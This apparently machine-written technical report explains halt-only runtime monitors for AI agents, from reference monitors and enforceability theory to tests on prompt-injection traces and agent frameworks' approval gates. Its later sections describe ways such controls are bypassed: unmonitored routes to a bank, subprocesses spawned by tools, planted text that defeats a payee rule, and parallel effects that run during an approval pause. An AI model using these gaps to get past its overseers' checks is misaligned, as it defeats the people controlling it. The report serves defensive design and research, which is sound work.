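# Halt-only monitors: when an independent warden can hold hard limits on an adaptive agent

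## What a halt-only monitor is and why it is kept apart from the optimiser

A halt-only monitor is a safety mechanism that watches another system act and can stop it, but can do nothing else. Engineers attach such monitors to systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict or check, such as software from an unknown author, a flight controller with a learned component or, more recently, a language-model agent that sends email, trades or moves money. The monitor has a short list of limits and stops the agent when its next action would cross one of them, but it does not help the agent do its job better.

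The *strategy agent* chooses actions to reach a goal and changes its behaviour with experience. The *warden* is a separate monitor that can *block* a single action while the agent carries on, or *halt* the agent altogether, but cannot choose actions towards a goal. "Halt-only" covers both powers because both only restrict the agent. The warden's limits are *hard invariants*, conditions that must hold at every moment and that nobody may trade for better performance. A speed limiter on a lorry enforces a hard invariant, but a bonus for careful driving does not, because a driver in a hurry can choose to forgo it.

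Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, decides whom to pay and when, and learns which payment times earn discounts. It may not send any recipient more than $10,000 a day. A warden between the agent and the bank totals each recipient's payments for the day and refuses any payment that would exceed the limit.

To do this the warden needs the *trace*, the sequence of actions the system has produced so far, or as much of it as the rule depends on. Here that is one running total for each recipient on each day. When the agent proposes to pay an amount v to recipient k on day w, the warden tests whether

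spent(k, w) + v ≤ 10,000

and lets the payment through only if the inequality holds. Say the agent paid a supplier $7,500 in the morning. A further $2,000 passes and brings the total to $9,500. A request for another $1,000 would make $10,500, so the warden blocks it, and the total stays at $9,500 because no money moved. The agent can still pay that supplier $500 today, or pay somebody else. A new total starts at midnight, by a clock that the agent cannot set.

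Ray (2026) uses nearly the same rule as a running example in *What Can Be Enforced?* and gives two standards for judging such a warden. It is *sound* if no sequence of proposals gets a violation past it, and *transparent* if it never alters a sequence that would have kept to the rule. A warden that refuses every payment is sound but useless. The counting warden meets both standards, provided its totals and clock are right, but it cannot tell a real invoice from a forged one. Because the invariant limits only the loss per recipient per day, the warden would still allow payments of $10,000 to each of forty fraudulent accounts.

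### Why the limit stays outside the agent

If the limit is placed inside the agent, as a penalty in its training or an instruction in its prompt, the agent may still breach it. With a penalty, an optimiser can gain by breaching the limit whenever the reward is larger than the penalty. Suppose the company trains the agent on a score in dollars and deducts $500 for each breach. A supplier then offers $600 off a $14,000 invoice for payment in full today. The highest-scoring action is to breach the limit, and a better optimiser will find it more reliably. Raising the penalty only raises the gain needed to outweigh it. Much of safe reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) has the same weakness, because it caps violations only in expectation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods generally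 permit failures on individual runs; its own formulation requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. The warden has no reward to weigh against the limit.

Instructions fail for a different reason. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an analysis of AI agents as operating systems, argues that a model receives its owner's rules and any untrusted data together, as one stream of text, which means that the data can override even a carefully worded rule. Some builders of trading agents therefore enforce limits outside the prompt. The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) cannot place an order until separate code has checked it against five fixed constraints, including a cap on each trade and a freeze on new positions once the portfolio has fallen too far from its peak. Earlier work had found risk guidance in the prompt unreliable.

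Restraint trained into the agent can also fail once a task is in progress. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes robot tests in which one control policy began turning on a stove, then handed over to a second policy trained to suppress that task. Some of the second policies left the stove off when they ran from the beginning, but turned it on in every episode in which they took over midway.

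Separation also keeps the warden small enough to verify. The payments warden is a table of totals, an addition and a comparison, so a competent programmer can read all of it in an afternoon, which nobody can do for the model that reads the invoices. Nuclear engineers have worked on this principle for decades, and Canadian rules require a power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from the systems that run the reactor. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) report that the Darlington plant's safety software had tens of thousands of lines and its control software hundreds of thousands. They argue that this tenfold gap understates the benefit, because the search required for verification grows exponentially with size. They also concede that complete separation may be impossible for some adaptive systems, where the safety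 component and the rest have to interact.

Separation also makes verification easier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that a separate safety mechanism does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes. A strategy agent that learns changes all the time, so its next update could invalidate a proof about the agent itself but would not affect a proof about the counting warden.

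*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a monitor trained by reinforcement learning, which picks the smallest set of tools an agent needs for each type of task. On a benchmark with 97 tasks and 949 attempts to plant malicious instructions, the monitor covered all the attacks that worked through tool calls, and the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by only one percentage point, to 89.7%. These results are good, and a learned monitor can fit its permissions to the task, which a fixed cap cannot do. But it makes the warden an optimiser again, and a test on 949 cases gives weaker assurance than a proof that covers every case.

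The warden can remove actions but cannot add any. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider proved which policies monitors of this type can enforce and observed that ruling out additional executions never violates such a policy. If a bug makes a payments warden refuse too much, it still lets nobody receive more than $10,000. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) applies the idea to software frameworks for AI agents, with a watchdog that can only reject an action the framework is holding for approval. If the watchdog crashes, the action stays on hold. If its rejection arrives late or twice, nothing further happens.

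Supporters conclude that a warden's worst error is an unnecessary stop, because if it misses a violation, the agent would have done the same harm without a warden. This conclusion is safe enough for payments but doubtful for a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure and an abrupt halt can release them, as Perez (2026) stresses in *The Law of Stop*. This report tests the claim later, when it discusses the state a halt leaves behind.

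### From the reference monitor to "using simplicity to control complexity"

The design dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel of experts how to contain a malicious user who was authorised to log in. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed building on a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do.

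Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a user can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, because any program that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough that someone can assure that its analysis and tests are complete, since otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

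One commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read input or write output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. The supervisor was also too large to serve as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already penetrated it.

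For the payments agent, these requirements mean that the agent cannot edit the totals or the cap, that no second route leads to the bank, and that the warden's code stays short. Researchers still use the requirements in much this form. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes the 1972 monitor as its standard threat model for tool calls, in which an attacker may influence what the agent reads and may know the policy, but cannot bypass, disable or rewrite the check. A reference monitor enforces whatever policy its owner supplies, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) states that the abstraction does not determine what that policy should be for an AI agent's transactions.

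Control engineers arrived at a similar separation, though they were more worried about faults than malice. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, summed it up in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she cannot verify. She runs the fast program inside a container where it can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A short check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

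Sha also considers human users. After major surgery, a patient may press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump as a whole has to be certifiably safe. The same reasoning underlies the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller backs up a complex one.

### Whether halting is enough

When the check fails, Sha's sorting system uses a slow program to produce a sorted list instead. The payments warden has no such fallback. Without the slow program, the user would get either a correct list or no list. The argument over halt-only monitors is largely about systems in which producing no output is dangerous.

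Supporters hold that a simple, separate check can bound a system that nobody understands. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) presents a current version of this claim and proves that the monitored trace satisfies its contract whatever actions the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about how the language model behaves, but it does assume that every effect passes through the monitor and that the monitor identifies each effect correctly. Both are engineering claims that people can inspect.

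Oh and colleagues argue that this kind of safety need not reduce performance. They consider a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states that some policy can keep safe forever. An agent that doesn't know the filter exists can still learn behind it and, in the long run, match the best safe policy. In their simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents committed no violations during training and ended up performing as well as the unfiltered agents or better.

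The critics' first point is that halting alone is too weak for anything with momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no limit because it has not hit the wall, but it will do so in about 14 milliseconds whatever anyone does. A warden would have to act much earlier, and would therefore need to compute which states still allow the car to stop.

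Sometimes there is no point at which refusing a command would help. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Cutting off the unconscious pilot's commands would have achieved nothing. Refusal can fall short for robots too. In the tests with the stove, *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* also records policies that left a forbidden task unfinished and dropped the bottle they were holding. Even the trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* does more than refuse, because one of its five constraints closes a losing position, which is itself a trade.

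The warden therefore needs corrective actions, and the critics' second point is that a warden strong enough to choose them must itself plan and optimise. The least restrictive filter in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) depends on the best outcome that any future sequence of actions could still achieve, and finding that outcome is a planning problem. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) equates the perfect filter with the exact solution of a game between the AI and an uncertain human, and warns that a filter with a poor fallback will have to intervene often. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not remove the need for planning, since it assumes that the perfect filter is already available.

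The critics are right about cars and aircraft, and the supporters' own performance theorem relies on a filter that substitutes actions. But their objection does not apply to the payments agent. Refusing a payment leaves the bank balance unchanged, and from every state the warden permits, doing nothing keeps every recipient at or under $10,000, so no planning is needed.

A warden that plans still keeps some advantages of separation. It can score distance from failure and ignore the task, so it has no task reward to trade against the limit. Planning makes it harder to verify, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a simpler option, in which the warden has one backup manoeuvre fixed in advance, such as braking hard, and checks only whether that manoeuvre would still work. This simpler check forbids some states from which a better plan could have recovered. Both kinds of warden lose the one-way authority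 of a halt-only monitor, because a monitor that can pull an aircraft out of a dive could also put one into a dive by mistake.

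## Check whether halting can enforce the invariant at all

A warden that can only refuse and stop cannot enforce some limits, however well built it is. It can enforce "Pay no recipient more than $10,000 a day", but not "Answer every customer eventually", because it cannot make the agent answer. Most proposed limits are harder to classify than these two, and it helps to classify them before writing any code.

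In 2000, Schneider worked out the basic test for whether halting can enforce a rule. He considered monitors that watch a program one step at a time and terminate it when its next step would break the rule. Such a monitor cannot read the program's source code, predict its later steps, or determine what it would have done in other circumstances.

### What an enforceable rule looks like

P(σ) means that the trace σ keeps the rule. The monitor watches a single run, so that run alone must show whether the rule was kept. A program obeys the rule exactly when P(σ) holds for every trace σ it can produce, each judged on its own. The monitor cannot detect a violation that can be found only by comparing two runs.

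The monitor also does not know the future. Suppose a trace τ breaks the rule as it stands, but a suitable next step would put things right. The program might stop at τ, perhaps because the power fails, so a monitor that lets τ happen is gambling. It has to prohibit τ, and then no continuation of τ can happen either. An enforceable rule must therefore treat all those continuations as violations too:

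if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.

Finally, the monitor has to intervene at some definite moment. If a run breaks the rule, it must do so within a finite number of steps:

if P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i,

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ.

A rule that meets all these conditions is a *safety property*, meaning that every violation shows at some finite point and nothing afterwards undoes it. The payments cap qualifies because one day's payments are enough to reveal a breach, the breach happens at one particular payment, and no later payment brings the total back down. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. "Safety" is a technical term here. A safety property may concern something trivial, and many dangerous outcomes violate no safety property.

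Schneider also described the *security automaton*, a machine that does the enforcing. It has a set of states, a starting state and a table that gives the next state for each permitted action. If the table has no entry for the program's next action, the monitor terminates the program.

His smallest example is an automaton that enforces "no message after a file read" with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Suppose an agent emails a greeting, reads a contract, adds up some figures and then tries to email a summary. The automaton starts in "no file read yet", permits the greeting and stays in that state. Reading the contract moves it to "file read", where it permits the arithmetic and again stays put. It has no transition for sending an email from "file read", so the monitor stops the agent before the summary is sent.

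The payments warden is the same machine with more states, one for each possible combination of totals. If several automata run side by side and any of them can stop the agent, together they enforce all their rules, so a builder can write and verify each limit separately.

The contract's owner probably wanted a different rule, under which outgoing messages reveal nothing about the contract's contents. That is an information-flow rule, and a single trace cannot show whether the agent followed it. Suppose the agent reads the contract and then emails "Let's talk on Tuesday". The trace is the same whether or not the email leaks anything. It leaks nothing if the agent would have proposed Tuesday whatever the contract said, but it reveals something about the price if the agent would have proposed Wednesday for a lower one.

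Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that implies there are none. "No message after a file read" is one such rule. Once the agent has read the contract, it sends nothing, so the contents cannot influence any message. The rule also forbids unrelated messages, such as an email about lunch.

Open-ended availability, such as the rule that no user may be refused a resource forever, fails for a different reason. However long a user has waited, access may still come at the next step, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Most rules with "eventually" in them have this problem. Schneider gives the example of an automaton that, once a customer has paid, lets the seller do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce this restriction, but the restriction doesn't guarantee delivery, since the seller may stop after being paid.

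### Which action completes the violation

Putting a deadline on the wait seems to solve the problem. "No user waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment and is permanent. Yet no monitor can enforce it, since terminating the program does not stop the clock. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, it becomes enforceable, because a terminated program takes no more steps. (Nobody gets served any sooner that way.)

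*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into an exact test. It divides actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. A clock tick is only observable, and for most parts of a computer system, an administrator's decision to change somebody's permissions is too.

Their theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A controllable action must cause every violation, and no later action can make the trace compliant again. A computer must be able to decide, for any finite trace, whether a compliant run could begin with it. The rule must also permit the empty trace, since otherwise the system is in breach before it has done anything.

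Two rules for the same system show the difference. The system produces failures, logins, requests, deliveries and clock ticks, but the monitor can observe only the failures and the ticks.

The first rule is "no login within three time units of a failure". The monitor cannot prevent failures or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the rule by counting the ticks since the last failure and refusing logins until enough time has passed. For example, if the trace so far is a failure followed by two ticks, the monitor refuses a login.

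The other rule is "deliver within three time units of a request". Suppose the trace is a request followed by three ticks. The rule is not yet broken, because the delivery may still arrive. A fourth tick without a delivery breaks it, and no monitor can refuse a tick. Halting the system after the third tick would not have helped, because a halted system delivers nothing. A monitor that refused the original request would be sound, but it would not be transparent, because it would also turn away requests that the system was going to serve on time.

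Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense and involve a period of three units, but a login completes the violation of one and a clock tick that of the other.

Price changes can break a trading warden's rule while the agent does nothing, as the passage of time can here. For example, a fall in the market can break the rule "the portfolio may never lose more than $50,000". The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* stops opening positions after a large enough fall, which limits further exposure but does not reverse the fall.

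A stricter rule would work if the agent only buys contracts outright, so that none can lose more than it cost. The warden adds past losses to the cost of everything the agent holds, and refuses any purchase that would take the sum above $50,000. Even if every contract becomes worthless, the loss stays within the limit. The rule also blocks some trades that would have been safe.

Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether a monitor could enforce a rule written as a finite automaton, although this may take a very long time for large rules. No program can decide this in every case for rules written as automata with a stack. This is a reason to write invariants in a simple language even when a richer one is available.

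### What holding actions back would add

So far the monitor has had to accept or refuse each action immediately. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave it more freedom in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They first confirmed that a monitor that can only halt enforces exactly those safety properties that permit the empty trace and can be checked by a computer on any finite trace. They then considered *edit automata*, which can suppress actions and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can let the program continue as if an action had gone through, hold the action in a buffer, and release it once the whole sequence turns out to be legal.

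The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because a confirmation can always still arrive. An edit automaton can enforce it anyway. It holds the agent's payment until a confirmation comes, then releases both. If no confirmation ever comes, the money never leaves. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

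In this way edit automata can enforce the *renewal properties*, in which an infinite run is valid exactly when it has infinitely many valid prefixes. These include every safety property and many others, but not some reasonable rules, such as "every resource that a program opens, it eventually closes". A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but after its first step at least one file is always open, so the automaton never reaches a point where it may empty its buffer.

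All this depends on the monitor being able to pretend that an action has happened, which it often cannot do outside a computer. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. The monitor cannot wait to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send the email, because no reply will come until the email is sent. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore sorts actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, do both or do neither. For example, a monitor can block an email but not write one on the program's behalf, and it can insert a delay but not remove one.

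Ray considers a gate that decides on each irreversible action before it takes effect. He proves (Theorem 1) that the gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property that some trace satisfies and the gate has enough memory to recognise every trace that has not yet broken the rule. Edit automata therefore lose their extra power when actions are irreversible.

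The proof for payments and confirmations compares two runs. The agent pays in both, but a confirmation follows only in the first. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate has the same information in both runs, so it must make the same decision. The first run is compliant, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. It therefore also allows the payment in the second run, and cannot get the money back. Ray shows that neither letting the gate substitute a different action nor letting it randomize its decisions enlarges the class of enforceable rules.

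A builder's options depend on who confirms the payment. If a manager confirms it, the builder can require the approval before the payment. "No payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property, so the warden can enforce it by refusing any payment that would break it. If the supplier confirms it with a receipt, the receipt cannot come first, because the supplier cannot acknowledge money that has not arrived, and no halting rule can guarantee that the receipt will follow.

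### Checking the rule itself

Theorem 1 assumes that someone has already written the rule as an automaton. Anyone who maintains a list of such rules will also want to check, at a minimum, that each rule can fire. A rule with a mistake in its conditions might never block anything, and its owner might conclude that the agent is behaving well.

Ray's Theorem 6 shows that for some rule languages this check is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Two counters are enough, if the rules can raise and lower them and test whether either is zero. A rule can then imitate any computer program and fire if and only if that program halts. A reliable checker would therefore solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

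Theorem 7 gives a check that always finishes for the $10,000 cap, because the cap's counters only rise and its rule compares each counter only with a fixed number, never with another counter. Each day gets a new counter, which the trusted clock labels with the date, so no counter is lowered at midnight. In whole dollars, the checker has to consider only 10,002 values for a total, from 0 to 10,000 plus a single value for "over the limit", since every total above the limit has the same consequence. It needs to consider only one recipient, because payments to one never affect another's total.

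Rate limits, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access" fall on the same side. A rule on the other side may still be enforceable. For example, a warden that tracks two bank balances can add, subtract and compare before each payment, but its owner has no general method for finding out in advance whether the rules can ever fire.

### The objection from undecidability

One objection is that if a program cannot check every list of rules, controlling a far more complicated AI agent seems hopeless. This objection usually rests on Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies the theorem to a rule much like the payments cap, that an agent "stays within its refund limit". In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*,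 Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply it to whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and conclude that guarantees have to come from the architecture instead of from checks on a finished model.

The best-known version is a proof by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) could decide whether running program R on input D will harm humans. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I and then carries out a harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore, no control function can let programs run if and only if they are harmless.

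The proof is sound, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that it covers only the case of arbitrary programs. Agents built from a restricted class that people know how to verify might therefore avoid the problem. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection and reject it, arguing that a superintelligent machine would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

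A better reply places no limit on how general the agent can be. The control function in the proof evaluates a whole program before it runs, whereas a warden evaluates the next action. A warden can therefore handle the program from the proof without knowing whether T will halt. It lets T run. If T never halts, no harm follows. If T halts, the program attempts the harmful act and the warden refuses it.

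Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, draws the same distinction by imagining a gatekeeper who reads a program and may admit it only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", a program that breaks it can always be caught by running it until the safe opens. But there may be no such evidence that a program obeys the rule, even when it does. One of his examples checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

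A time limit makes it decidable whether a program will attempt a forbidden operation, but deciding can still take a long time. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a pre-check that is always right must take about as long as running the program up to the limit in a warden, a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation if it comes up. For those programs, checking the code in advance has no advantage over watching it run, unless the checker sometimes errs or declines to answer. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are typically ones that somebody has constructed to be hard. This finding is less reassuring when the agent might have a reason to construct them.

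*Intent-Driven Computing* also objects that runtime monitors observe effects only after execution, when the damage may already have happened. This objection applies to a monitor that reads logs, but not to a warden that checks each payment before the bank receives it.

So the objection does not rule out wardens, but the reply to it covers only rules that somebody has managed to state in terms of recognisable actions. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the harmful act is a single, clearly marked operation that a warden could recognise at once, but real harm is seldom marked this way. A warden can test a payment's recipient and amount, whereas deciding whether an email will hurt someone requires a fallible judge.

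A warden may also refuse any action when it cannot determine whether that action would break the invariant. This keeps the warden sound but makes it less transparent, because it blocks some of the agent's harmless work.

The warden also does not clear runs in advance, so the owner of the payments agent cannot find out on Monday whether Friday's run will finish without hitting a limit. The warden may block the run after nineteen of twenty payments, and for some jobs stopping partway is worse than never starting.

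Finally, the objection applies again in full when the proposed action is itself a program, such as a script the agent has just written. No algorithm can determine in general whether running a script will break the rule. The warden can refuse all scripts, or it can let a script run in an environment where the warden must approve each of its effects. If the warden instead reads the script and approves it as a whole, it has all the limits of Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper.

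### Temporal rules on recorded agent runs

A rule can pass every test so far and still stop too much ordinary work or too little harm. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both for five general rules. The rules are written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Each requires approval before a certain type of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. All five are safety properties, and a warden could refuse the action that would complete a violation.

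They then replayed existing records of AI agents through MonPoly, a program that checks such rules. One set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, and the main results concern runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Another set, STAC, consists of attacks that chain together tool calls that look harmless individually.

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
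|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs, no attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The last row shows that the rules are imprecise, since a warden that enforced them would interrupt nearly three in ten ordinary runs. This figure is uncertain because there were only 123 such runs, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 22%. Errors in sorting the tools into types do not explain the high rate, which stayed between 26% and 44% under four different ways of sorting.

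The main cause is that the AgentDojo records contain no approvals. The user speaks once, at the start, and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything along the way. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore becomes a ban on risky actions. In the banking tasks, where both the attacks and the legitimate work involve moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

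A more specific rule, which allowed transfers only to payees already in the account's records, did better than the general rule on moving money. It lowered the share of ordinary banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, though detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but across 700 ordinary banking runs by many models, the specific rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged.

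The specific rule is only as reliable as the history it uses. When an attacker planted text in the record, a simple version of the rule missed 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A version that trusted only the answers to the agent's own lookups withstood the same attack and detected just as much, although an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could presumably still defeat it.

For a warden, it also matters when a rule fires. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, some rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A warden that checks calls before they run could in principle have stopped both groups, but these were replays, so nobody knows what the agents would have done after a refusal. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules to pick out runs for human review and advise against using them as a gate. They are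 clearly right on these figures. The payee rule is closer to something a bank could enforce, though it too would have stopped about a quarter of the ordinary banking runs.

### Sorting a proposed invariant

Suppose a shop wants to put three limits on an agent that handles refunds. The agent must never refund a customer more than they have paid, must never let the refund account go overdrawn, and must answer every complaint within two days. Answering the following questions in order shows which of these limits a warden can enforce.

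1. Can a single trace prove a violation? For all three limits it can. For "reveal nothing about other customers' orders" it cannot, and the shop would need a stricter rule that a single trace can settle, such as never letting the agent open other customers' orders.

2. Is there a moment after which nothing can repair the violation? Again all three pass, the complaints rule only because it has a deadline. A rule that something must happen "eventually" fails here, unless the shop can turn it round into a rule that one thing may happen only after another.

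3. Can the warden refuse the action that completes the violation? An excessive refund is the agent's own action, so the first limit is enforceable as it stands. (It compares one counter with another, which puts it outside the rules that Ray's check covers, but the warden can still apply it.) A bank fee could overdraw the account without the agent doing anything. That limit is enforceable in a stricter form, if the shop can put a ceiling on what others may withdraw before the next top-up: the warden refuses any refund that would leave less than that amount. Without such a ceiling, halting cannot enforce it. For the complaints rule it is the clock that completes the violation, and short of accepting no complaints, no stricter form will help. The shop needs somebody to answer them.

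4. Can the warden compute the test exactly, before the action takes effect, from records the agent cannot alter? Payments and refunds are numbers, so this is feasible. A rule that depends on what a message means needs a fallible judge, and a rule whose effect the agent can reach by another route needs that route closed first.

5. How much ordinary work would the rule stop? The shop can replay it on past runs in which nothing went wrong and count the refusals. If a stricter form would stop more work than the shop can afford to lose, the shop should treat the original limit as one that halting cannot enforce, and look for another kind of control.

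## Put every effect under the warden's control and make the halt take hold

Every enforcement theorem in the previous section assumes *complete mediation*, which means that every effect passes through the warden before it reaches the world. The theorems cover only the warden's decisions, so they don't protect against a payment that bypasses the warden.

Suppose the payments warden guards the bank's payment interface and counts correctly. The agent also has a web browser that someone in finance left logged in to the bank's website. It can write to a folder from which the accounting program uploads a batch of payments every night, and it can email an account manager at the bank who sometimes makes transfers on request. The $10,000 cap covers only the payment interface, so the warden's log would show perfect compliance even if the agent exceeded the cap through the other routes.

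### List the paths from the agent to the world

The owner can find these routes by working backwards from the effect, which here is money leaving the account. Which credentials can move money, who or what holds each of them, and can the agent influence the holder? A list that starts from the agent's tools tends to contain only the paths that somebody intended. Others are easy to miss:

- Programs that a tool starts. As Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, point out, one accepted tool call can expand into a shell, scripts, compiled programs and subprocesses. A check on the original call examines none of them.
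- Files and other processes. The agent may write something that does nothing by itself but that another program, with wider permissions, acts on later.
- Anything that was already running. If a process starts before its policy is in place, or a connection opens before the agent reads a confidential file, a check made only at the start will miss what follows.
- Tools that do not exist. In one set of tests in *Stop Means Stop*, Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, invented tool names so often that 117 of 1,000 runs were unusable. Whatever code handles an unknown name needs the same check as the real tools.
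- Leftovers, such as retries, tasks that outlive a cancellation, and old code that nobody has deleted.

The owner can guard a path or remove it, and removing it leaves less to verify. If the finance department logs the browser out, sends the nightly batch through the warden, and tells the bank to accept only instructions sent with the warden's credential, only the path through the warden remains.

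### Three places for the warden

An *agent framework* is the software that turns a language model's proposals into tool calls and runs them. A warden can sit inside the framework, at the boundary where a tool acts on the outside world, or in the operating system underneath.

| Position | What the warden can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the framework | The plan, the conversation, each tool call and its arguments | Effects that the framework runs without waiting for the check |
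| At the tool boundary | Each tool call, its arguments and its approval | Tools that nobody connected to the warden; what a script does after it starts |
| In the operating system | Files, processes and network connections, whichever program uses them | Amounts, purposes and other meaning; anything that happens on another machine |

When an agent pays a supplier $2,000, a warden inside the framework can read the invoice that prompted the payment. At the tool boundary, it can read the recipient and the amount, which is all it needs to enforce the cap. At the operating system level, only an encrypted message to the bank's address is visible, so a $2,000 payment can't be distinguished from a $200,000 one. However, only the operating system can stop a program nobody thought about from contacting the bank on its own.

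Frameworks usually come with an approval feature, but these features do not stop what most people would expect them to. The framework does have the most context, which makes it look like the natural place to enforce the halt.

### Effects that run during an approval pause

Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, published *Stop Means Stop* in July 2026 to test the stop controls of six open-source frameworks. Khan first wrote down what an operator would assume the controls do, as a *barrier contract* with four clauses:

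1. While a run waits for a decision, no effect that the approval gate covers takes place.
2. A rejected effect never takes place.
3. When a run resumes, each effect takes place at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of the run takes place.

An effect takes place at its *commit point*, after which the tool cannot undo it. An email's commit point is its handover for delivery. Khan infers these clauses from the names of the controls and the wording of the documentation, since no vendor promised them as a formal specification. Khan calls the result a mismatch between what operators expect and what they get, and leaves open whether each case is a bug or a design choice.

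The main tests used no language model. Each was a small workflow of ordinary functions in which every effect added a line to a log at its commit point, so the result depended only on the framework. The tests covered six frameworks, counting the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph separately. The others were LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI offers human review only after a tool has run, so it has no prior approval to test. In all five of the other frameworks, an effect took place while the workflow was waiting for approval.

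The failure arises when an agent does two things at once. Suppose it proposes a $9,000 payment, which needs a manager's approval, and in the same step an email telling the supplier the money is on its way. The framework pauses the payment branch but lets the email branch finish. By the time the manager rejects the payment, the supplier has already read the email. A faster manager would not help, because the email goes out before the framework returns control to anyone who could decide.

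Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate, to find out which effects escape. All 577 effects that ran in parallel with the gate in the same step took place during the pause. None of the 363 effects that depended on the gate did, nor did any of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step. A LangGraph developer can therefore protect an action by making it depend on the approval, but has to know to do so.

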